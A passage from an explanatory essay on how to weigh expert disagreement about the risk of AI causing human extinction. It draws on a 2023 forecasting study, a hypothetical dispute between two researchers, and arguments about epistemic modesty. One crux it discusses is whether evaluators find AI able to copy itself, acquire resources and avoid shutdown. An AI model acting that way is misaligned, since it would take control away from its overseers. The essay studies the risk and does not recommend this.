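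Nobody in the study was near 99 percent, so it shows little about how someone like Yampolskiy would respond to such an exchange. The two groups' estimates also nearly met by the end, with the most worried sceptic at 2 percent and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4 percent. In terms of odds, the sceptics disagreed with one another far more than the concerned participants did. The sceptics' initial estimates ran from one in a billion to 3 percent. Many sceptics didn't think AI was safe, and one said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk".

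### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates. They tested 33 of them in ten-minute forecasts and examined a few for longer. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it happened. The organisers calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

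A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction from AI at 25 percent, but would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent if an event she considers 20 percent likely happened. If it doesn't happen, she must raise her estimate to 29.7 percent, because 0.2 × 6.2 plus 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. The percentages for each group in the table are medians, so they don't always average out this way.

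| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
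| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a solution, in principle, to making AI safe | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The first of these was among the best for bringing the two groups together. The question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that the best models could do all three things outside a controlled setting. If the answer was yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, while a no would reassure the concerned group a little, because these abilities would not have appeared despite years of progress. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical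 pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

One reason for this is arithmetic. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of learning something that would raise her estimate to 1 percent, since a 10 percent chance of being at 1 percent already contributes the full 0.1. By the same reasoning, she can't give more than a 0.4 percent chance to learning something that would raise it to 25 percent. Anyone with a very low or very high estimate therefore has to think that strong evidence against it is unlikely to turn up. Someone at 99 percent, for example, can't consistently give more than a 2 percent chance to finding evidence that would bring him down to 50.

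Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. Learning that the American economy had grown by 4 percent a year, or that the US government had required companies to test AI systems before releasing them, wouldn't have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. Even if experts agreed on a solution in principle, the sceptics' estimate wouldn't change, though the concerned group's would fall to 2 percent.

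Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics this meant superforecasters, and for the concerned group it meant safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect those they trust to change their minds only in response to surprising new evidence, though loyalty to a group could produce the same pattern. The concerned group would also respond somewhat if superforecasters became more worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't respond at all if safety researchers became less worried.

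Most of the cruxes don't resolve until 2030. An event such as a declared war between major powers would settle its question early if it happened, but its absence can't count fully until the deadline. The concerned group would therefore have to wait until then for the full reassurance of a no on the METR question. The sceptics would learn most from a yes, which could come at any time.

### The next thousand years

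Despite their different estimates of extinction, the two groups agreed about much else. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of the mental work that matters to the economy. The median for the concerned group was 88 percent. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

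The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed widely about a less extreme catastrophe. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median estimate was 1 percent and the concerned group's was 32 percent. That gap is larger in percentage points than the one over existential catastrophe, but much smaller in odds. The concerned group's odds were about 47 times the sceptics', compared with more than 200 times for existential catastrophe at the end of the project. The sceptics' doubt that AI could kill the last survivors explains part of their low estimate for existential catastrophe, but they also thought mass killing on a smaller scale was unlikely this century.

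The gap narrowed when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and added two outcomes to extinction from AI: the loss of half the population because of AI with the wrong goals, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that at least one of the three would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. Because the organisers changed both the period and the outcomes, you can't tell how much each change narrowed the gap. Two people could also give the same total but disagree about which outcome was likely.

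But timing is part of the explanation. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group thought more about the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

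Neither group has a record of forecasting over such long periods. Most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years, and many participants said their long-range numbers were rough. The sceptics' answers are still consistent with one another. Someone who thinks AI will take over from humans in 2450 can put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 close to zero without thinking AI is safe.

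## Whether the extinction dispute is like the $450 answer

Two hypothetical researchers, Nina and Omar, have both spent years reading about AI. Nina thinks there is a 99 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Omar thinks the chance is 0.01 percent. They agree on what counts as extinction, so they are answering the same question. To Nina, Omar seems to be refusing to think about what a superintelligence could do, while to Omar, Nina seems to be prophesying doom and attaching probabilities to it. Each would like to dismiss the other the way you would dismiss a friend who says that five diners owe $450 each.

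The table compares the two disputes.

| Feature | A share of $450 | 99 percent against 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple check | Compare the share with the total | None that one side skipped and would accept |
| Likely explanation | A joke, drink or a misplaced decimal point | Different judgements on several hard questions |
| Sense of absurdity | Usually only yours | Mutual |
| Disagreement expected | No | Yes |
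| Record of past disputes | Long, and settled by calculator | None on questions like this |
| Looking up the answer | Takes seconds | Impossible before 2100, unless extinction comes first |

### Looking for a check

You can rely on comparing $450 with the total because your friend probably didn't make the comparison and would withdraw her answer if she did. Omar might propose a similar check on Nina's figure by pointing out that humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far. Nina might answer that large mammals died out on most continents soon after a more intelligent species arrived. But they both already know these facts. Nina thinks humanity's survival shows little about machines cleverer than people, since there have never been any, and Omar points out that the large mammals didn't design the humans who hunted them.

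So each has considered the other's check, and neither accepts it. The sceptics and worried experts who spent eight weeks on such points in 2023 ended with about the same views they started with. A comparison that able people understand and still consider irrelevant can't settle the extinction dispute the way the total on the bill settles the $450 one.

One check that both might accept is to ask how likely their own argument is to contain a mistake. People who give extreme figures may well skip it. But it would make both somewhat less certain without showing which one is wrong, whereas the total on the bill rules out $450 and not $43.

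### What could explain so large a gap

Nina and Omar aren't joking, since people don't usually spend years on a joke. One of them could have impaired judgement, but both have colleagues who largely agree with them and who can't all be impaired. A slip could produce a wrong figure, but someone would have caught it over years of argument.

That leaves ordinary errors of judgement, which are common on hard questions. Knowing that you are sober and sincere then gives you very little reason to favour your own view, as it did the diners who each did the sum once in their heads.

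The gap between them could be this large without either having suffered a breakdown or made a blunder. Each could have reached an extreme figure by multiplying several moderate probabilities, as sceptics and worried experts both tend to do, though those probabilities may be wrong.

### Absurdity, surprise and track records

Nina and Omar each find the other's figure insane, like the two diners who scoffed at $28 and $280. Those diners could look back at similar disputes and see whose reaction had been right. Nobody has such a record for human extinction. Oktar and colleagues also found that people who are certain tend to see their opponents as incompetent, so Nina and Omar would probably react this way whoever was right.

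When a sober friend says $450, you learn something about her because you would never have predicted that answer. Before they met, Nina knew that some computer scientists put the risk near zero, and Omar knew that some safety researchers put it near certainty. So neither can conclude from the other's figure alone that the other has become irrational.

Nina and Omar can't defend their figures by saying they expected the disagreement, either. Vavova considers a restaurant bill an easy case because it's clear what the evidence is, how to evaluate it and how to tell who is good at evaluating it. The fewer of these things are clear, the less confident you should have been from the start. With extinction from AI, people dispute all three. They disagree about whether the fate of the mammoths is relevant, how much a theoretical argument should count, and whether success in forecasting tournaments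 or in machine learning is the better sign of good judgement. If Nina says she always knew there were people like Omar, she still has to explain how a figure of 99 percent makes any allowance for them. Omar has the same problem with his figure at the opposite extreme.

The best evidence about who is reliable comes from short-term forecasts, on which the superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Nobody has a track record of forecasts about the rest of the century. Omar can't be proved right until 2100, and nobody will be alive to confirm Nina's view if she is right. By 2030 we should know whose short-term expectations were better, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect trust in either side's estimates for 2100.

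Nina and Omar therefore lack most of the reasons you have for dismissing your friend's answer of $450. They also lack the long shared record that gives you reason to think you and your friend are equally likely to be right when your friend says $45. They would need some other reason to dismiss each other.

### What each side can say against the other

Nina might say that Omar has missed a decisive consideration. He expects engineers to find and fix the faults in AI, as they did with jet engines. But engineers can study the wreckage of a failed engine, whereas a superintelligence that failed badly enough would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Omar might reply that Nina's argument takes many steps, all about machines that nobody has built, and that she has overlooked how quickly small doubts about the steps add up.

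As they stand, both replies violate Independence. Nina's point is decisive only if her reasoning about extinction is correct, which Omar disputes. She could try treating the extinction question as a trick question instead. Perhaps she used to expect gradual repair, and changed her mind when she realised that the engineers might not survive the first serious failure. Under Independence, she may use the fact that she once held his view and gave it up. But Omar may have feared extinction as a student and stopped when he tried to write down how an AI would reach everyone on Earth. Each of them would then have considered and rejected the other's view.

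With the restaurant voucher, you could explain the trick to your friend in ten seconds. Nina can explain her point too, and should take note of how people respond. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the point is decisive. Suppose also that nine in ten able people who understand it would accept it if it were decisive, and half would if it weren't. She explains it to three able colleagues, who can soon state it as well as she can, and all three reject it. If they made up their minds independently, her confidence that it is decisive should fall from 90 percent to about 7 percent. It may still be a good point, and extinction may still be likely, but she can no longer assume that anyone who rejects it has missed it.

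Nina shouldn't run this calculation on the eleven sceptics in the 2023 study, because the organisers picked them for being sceptics. Omar can't run it on the eleven worried experts either. But those experts could explain how difficult it would be to kill everyone, and they still thought extinction far more likely than he does, so it's hard for him to say that people like Nina just haven't thought about the difficulty.

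Unfamiliarity with the arguments is a better reason to discount someone, because you can find out what people have read without deciding whether AI will kill everyone. In Field's survey, a third of the experts had at most heard of the AI alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nina may give those experts' opinions about extinction less weight, provided she does the same to people on her own side who know as little. Omar could answer that the most worried respondents knew less about ordinary machine learning, but the difference was slight. However, Omar has read everything Nina has, so she can't discount him for unfamiliarity, even if she can discount some of the people who agree with him.

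Omar might also say that people become AI safety researchers because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement is unsurprising. Nina might reply that people who expect AI to kill everyone are unlikely to take jobs building it. She could add that superforecasters earned their reputation on near-term questions, which may favor people who expect little to change. Field's respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry averaged 3.57. Each group may have learned something from its work, or people may have chosen work that suited their opinions, and we can't tell which from the averages.

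It is legitimate to discount people's opinions because of selection, much as you would discount a father's opinion of his daughter's violin playing. But selection justifies less than Nina and Omar want. If someone would have said 99 percent whatever the evidence was, her saying it is no evidence for or against extinction, and you should believe what you believed before she spoke. Omar also has to ask how he came to his own opinion, and whether he would be working where he does if he had reached a different one. In the almanac case, you could distrust the stranger's almanac because you knew that yours came from a good publisher, but neither Nina nor Omar knows anything comparable about where their own outlook came from.

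### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* is a general defence of disagreeing with experts. He argues that respected institutions often have bad incentives and that an outsider can sometimes see where they are failing, and one of his examples is the Bank of Japan's monetary policy. He also attacks epistemic modesty, which Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) loosely summarises as reluctance to believe that you know better than the average person.

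One argument for modesty treats each person's brain as a box that produces opinions. On this argument, you received your box at random, so you have no reason to think it is better than average. Yudkowsky answers that he has studied probability and practised correcting for common biases, and that he should use this information about his box when he estimates his own accuracy. A defender of modesty will say that every crackpot thinks his own methods are good. Yudkowsky replies that no rule of thinking can stop a crackpot from misusing it, just as no programming language can stop people from writing bad programs.

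He also argues that modesty has absurd consequences. Dreamers often don't know they are dreaming, so if you could use only the fact that you think you are awake, you would have to believe there is about a one in three chance you are asleep. The first superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was a patient in a psychiatric hospital, because everyone who has so far claimed to be far more intelligent than any human has been wrong.

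These examples count against a rule that lets you describe yourself only in very broad terms. They don't count against Independence, which lets you use facts about how you reached your opinion. Those facts can include your training in probability, so Yudkowsky may cite his methods, but he then needs evidence that people who use them tend to be right when they disagree with experts.

His own practice comes close to this. He spent about two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back. His colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to find some volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. The script failed badly, and he now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. It is sensible to use her track record this way, even though it is very short.

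Some published replies are about whether Yudkowsky's record of disagreeing with experts is good enough. Gregory Lewis, in the discussion of his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, reduces Yudkowsky's position to two claims: that experts do badly enough on a fair number of questions for a careful outsider to beat them, and that the outsider can reliably tell which questions these are. If both are true, you may bet against the experts. Otherwise, Lewis thinks you should defer to them, though it may be worth doing further research as if your own view were right, because you might discover something.

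Lewis thinks Yudkowsky and his circle have a poor record. He says specialists in subjects like free will, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics are usually unimpressed by the circle's answers. He also thinks the book's two success stories are weak, since Yudkowsky took his argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognised authority and the other is about a medical treatment for one person.

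Others in the discussion disagreed. One said this didn't match their experience of talking to physicists. Another argued that good ideas can take decades to spread from one field to another, so a well-read outsider may be ahead of the specialists. Lewis replied that philosophers had known similar ideas since the logical positivists of a century ago and hadn't found them especially persuasive. As the exchange shows, it is hard to score someone's record on questions that have no agreed answers, and the extinction dispute has the same problem.

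*Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, another reply to the book, agrees that you should judge case by case whether experts have missed a good idea. But its author finds this fairly obvious and hadn't met anyone with the extreme modesty that Yudkowsky attacks. Lewis's view is one strong version of this modesty. He also posted his essay under the name Thrasymachus, and one reader of it warned people not to assume that his view was Yudkowsky's only target.

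Lewis does credit Yudkowsky's community with one big success, AI. Counting a figure of 99 percent as part of that success would be circular, because nobody knows yet whether the figure is right. Many AI researchers have come to accept that the danger deserves serious attention, and Omar may accept that too.

*Book review* says that people who claim to see problems others have missed should have decent evidence that they are above average. Yudkowsky warns, in *Living in an Inadequate World*, that a sloppy thinker will find broken institutions everywhere. Omar can use the book as easily as Nina can. He might say that AI safety is the failing institution, a small field whose members mostly share a conclusion and whose main prediction nobody can test in time. Yudkowsky is right that either of them may reject a group of experts after finding a fault in how the group works, but they can't work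 out from that fault how likely extinction is.

### Why Nina and Omar may not be peers

The best reason for not splitting the difference is that Nina and Omar also disagree about many questions related to extinction, such as whether engineers can choose an AI's goals, how quickly the world can change and how well governments respond to danger. Nina thinks Omar is wrong about most of these, so even if she sets aside her reasoning about extinction, she still expects him to be wrong about it. On Elga's view, she needn't count him as a peer, just as Ann needn't count Beth as one.

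They also weigh evidence differently. Nina gives more weight to arguments about how an AI would behave, while Omar gives more weight to how often anything similar has happened.

Christensen explains why this doesn't work, using the example of two doctors who have the same evidence about a patient. Theory A is simpler, theory B fits the symptoms slightly better, and the doctors disagree because one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit. Suppose you are the doctor who favours A, and the treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks it would be wrong to tell your colleague that her opinion is as well supported as yours and then order the treatment anyway. On his view, you should either move toward her opinion or conclude that she has weighed the evidence badly.

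Nina therefore can't keep her figure by saying that Omar just has a different worldview. She has to think that his way of weighing evidence works less well than hers on questions like this one. She may have a reason, since past frequencies are a poor guide to something that has never happened. Omar has a reason too, because long theoretical arguments often contain unnoticed mistakes. Neither reason assumes an answer about extinction, so Independence allows both, but neither is strong enough to justify ignoring the other person.

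Under the rule Christensen prefers, Nina must move toward Omar's view only as far as she has good independent reason to trust him. She has strong reasons to think he is sincere and well informed, but only weak ones to think he reasons well about extinction. So she should move toward his view, but less than you move toward a friend's answer of $45.

Their dispute is also tied to fewer other disagreements than Ann and Beth's. The two groups in the 2023 study largely agreed on how much mental work AI would do better than humans by 2100. They also largely agreed that some tests of AI systems before 2030 would bear on the risk. If Nina and Omar have this much in common, they can judge each other partly on questions they both know how to answer.

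Even if Nina could ignore Omar, she would still have to justify her 99 percent estimate. Suppose she would think extinction 10 percent likely without her main argument. Even if that argument implied that extinction was certain, it could support 99 percent only if its chance of a serious flaw was below about 1.1 percent. If Omar would also think extinction 10 percent likely without his main argument, he could stay at 0.01 percent only if that argument implied that extinction was impossible and had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Either of them might have a more extreme estimate without their main argument, but would then need to defend that estimate as well.

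Entanglement also gives Nina and Omar little reason to discount disagreement from people who share most of their outlook, who, as Elga points out, are the people they are most likely to count as peers. The worried experts in the 2023 study accepted much of what Nina believes about dangerous goals and the difficulty of control, yet their median estimate was 20 percent. Her odds of extinction are about 400 times theirs. The sceptics finished with a median of 0.12 percent, so their odds are about 12 times Omar's. Nina can't blame her allies' lower figure on a long list of related mistakes, because she doesn't think they have made many. Omar has the same problem with his allies, although the gap is smaller and some of them gave estimates even lower than his. These comparisons don't show whether Nina or Omar is closer to the truth, and they depend on whom the organisers invited.

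### What conciliation would recommend

If Nina and Omar did count each other as peers, they might average their figures and settle on about 49.5 percent. Or they might take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. Nina's odds are 99 to 1 and Omar's are 1 to 9,999, so the result is about 1 to 10, or 9 percent.

The two rules differ so much because Omar's figure is further from even odds than Nina's. Her odds are about two factors of ten above even and his are four below, so the midpoint is one factor of ten below. Moving to that midpoint changes each person's odds about a thousandfold, but her probability falls by 90 percentage points while his rises by only 9. If they average their probabilities instead, each moves by 49.5 points, but his odds rise nearly ten-thousandfold while hers fall only about a hundredfold.

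Both rules can also give odd results. If Omar had said one in a billion, the average would still be 49.5 percent, although he would be far more confident than before. The geometric mean would fall from 9 percent to about 0.03 percent, even though nobody can tell a good forecast of one in a billion from a good forecast of one in a million. If he had said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever Nina said.

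Conciliationism doesn't require them to follow either rule. Christensen rejects splitting the difference as a general policy, and notes that neither side of the debate has given precise directions for responding to disagreement. In a note, Elga gives a version of his view for opinions expressed as probabilities. He says your new credence should be the one you would have thought right before considering the question, supposing that people like the two of you would reach these figures in these circumstances.

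That credence need not lie halfway between the two figures on any scale. Suppose that in a world heading for extinction, 3 percent of researchers would say 99 percent and 10 percent would say 0.01 percent. In a world that will survive, 2 percent would say 99 percent and 15 percent would say 0.01 percent. If you picked two researchers at random, you would be equally likely to hear this pair of answers in either world, since 3 times 10 equals 2 times 15. If you thought extinction was 5 percent likely before you heard them, you should still think so afterwards. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if there would be people like Nina and Omar whether or not extinction was coming, you learn very little from their existence.

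Asking more people therefore makes sense. The table adds three medians from the 2022 and 2023 studies: 20 percent for the worried experts, 3 percent for the tournament's AI experts and 0.38 percent for its superforecasters. Each group is counted as one person, with no adjustment for small differences in what the groups were estimating.

| Whose estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
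| Nina and Omar | 49.5% | 9% |
| Nina, Omar and the three medians | 24.5% | 4.7% |
| The three medians alone | 7.8% | 3% |

The results show how much the answer depends on the people between Nina and Omar. If you use only Nina's and Omar's figures, the answer is 9 percent or 49.5 percent, depending on the rule, but if you leave both of them out, the two rules give answers less than five percentage points apart. The results aren't an estimate of the risk, since the weights are arbitrary and the figures are several years old.

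Elga thinks that if 99 people you count as peers have each assessed a question independently, your own opinion should count for very little beside theirs. Researchers who study AI risk haven't worked independently, because they read the same essays and talk to one another. So the opinions of a hundred of them are weaker evidence than a hundred independent assessments would be, though probably much stronger evidence than one.

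You can also count the same opinion twice without noticing. In an example from *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Adam gives a claim 80 percent, while Beatrice and Charlie each give it 40, so the average is about 53. If Beatrice moves to 60 because of Adam's estimate, the average becomes 60, which counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Averaging the sceptics' estimates with Hinton's public figure would have a similar effect, because he had already lowered that figure to allow for people like them.

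Lewis recommends keeping two figures, one for how likely the claim seems on your own reasoning and one for what you believe after taking account of other people's views. He thinks the first is usually more useful to publish. Someone in the discussion of his essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight, with each person combining their own observation with the average guess so far. The more people deferred to the average, the more slowly it approached the true weight. Nina and Omar therefore have a reason to keep publishing the figures their own arguments support, as long as they label them as such and don't mistake them for what they should believe.
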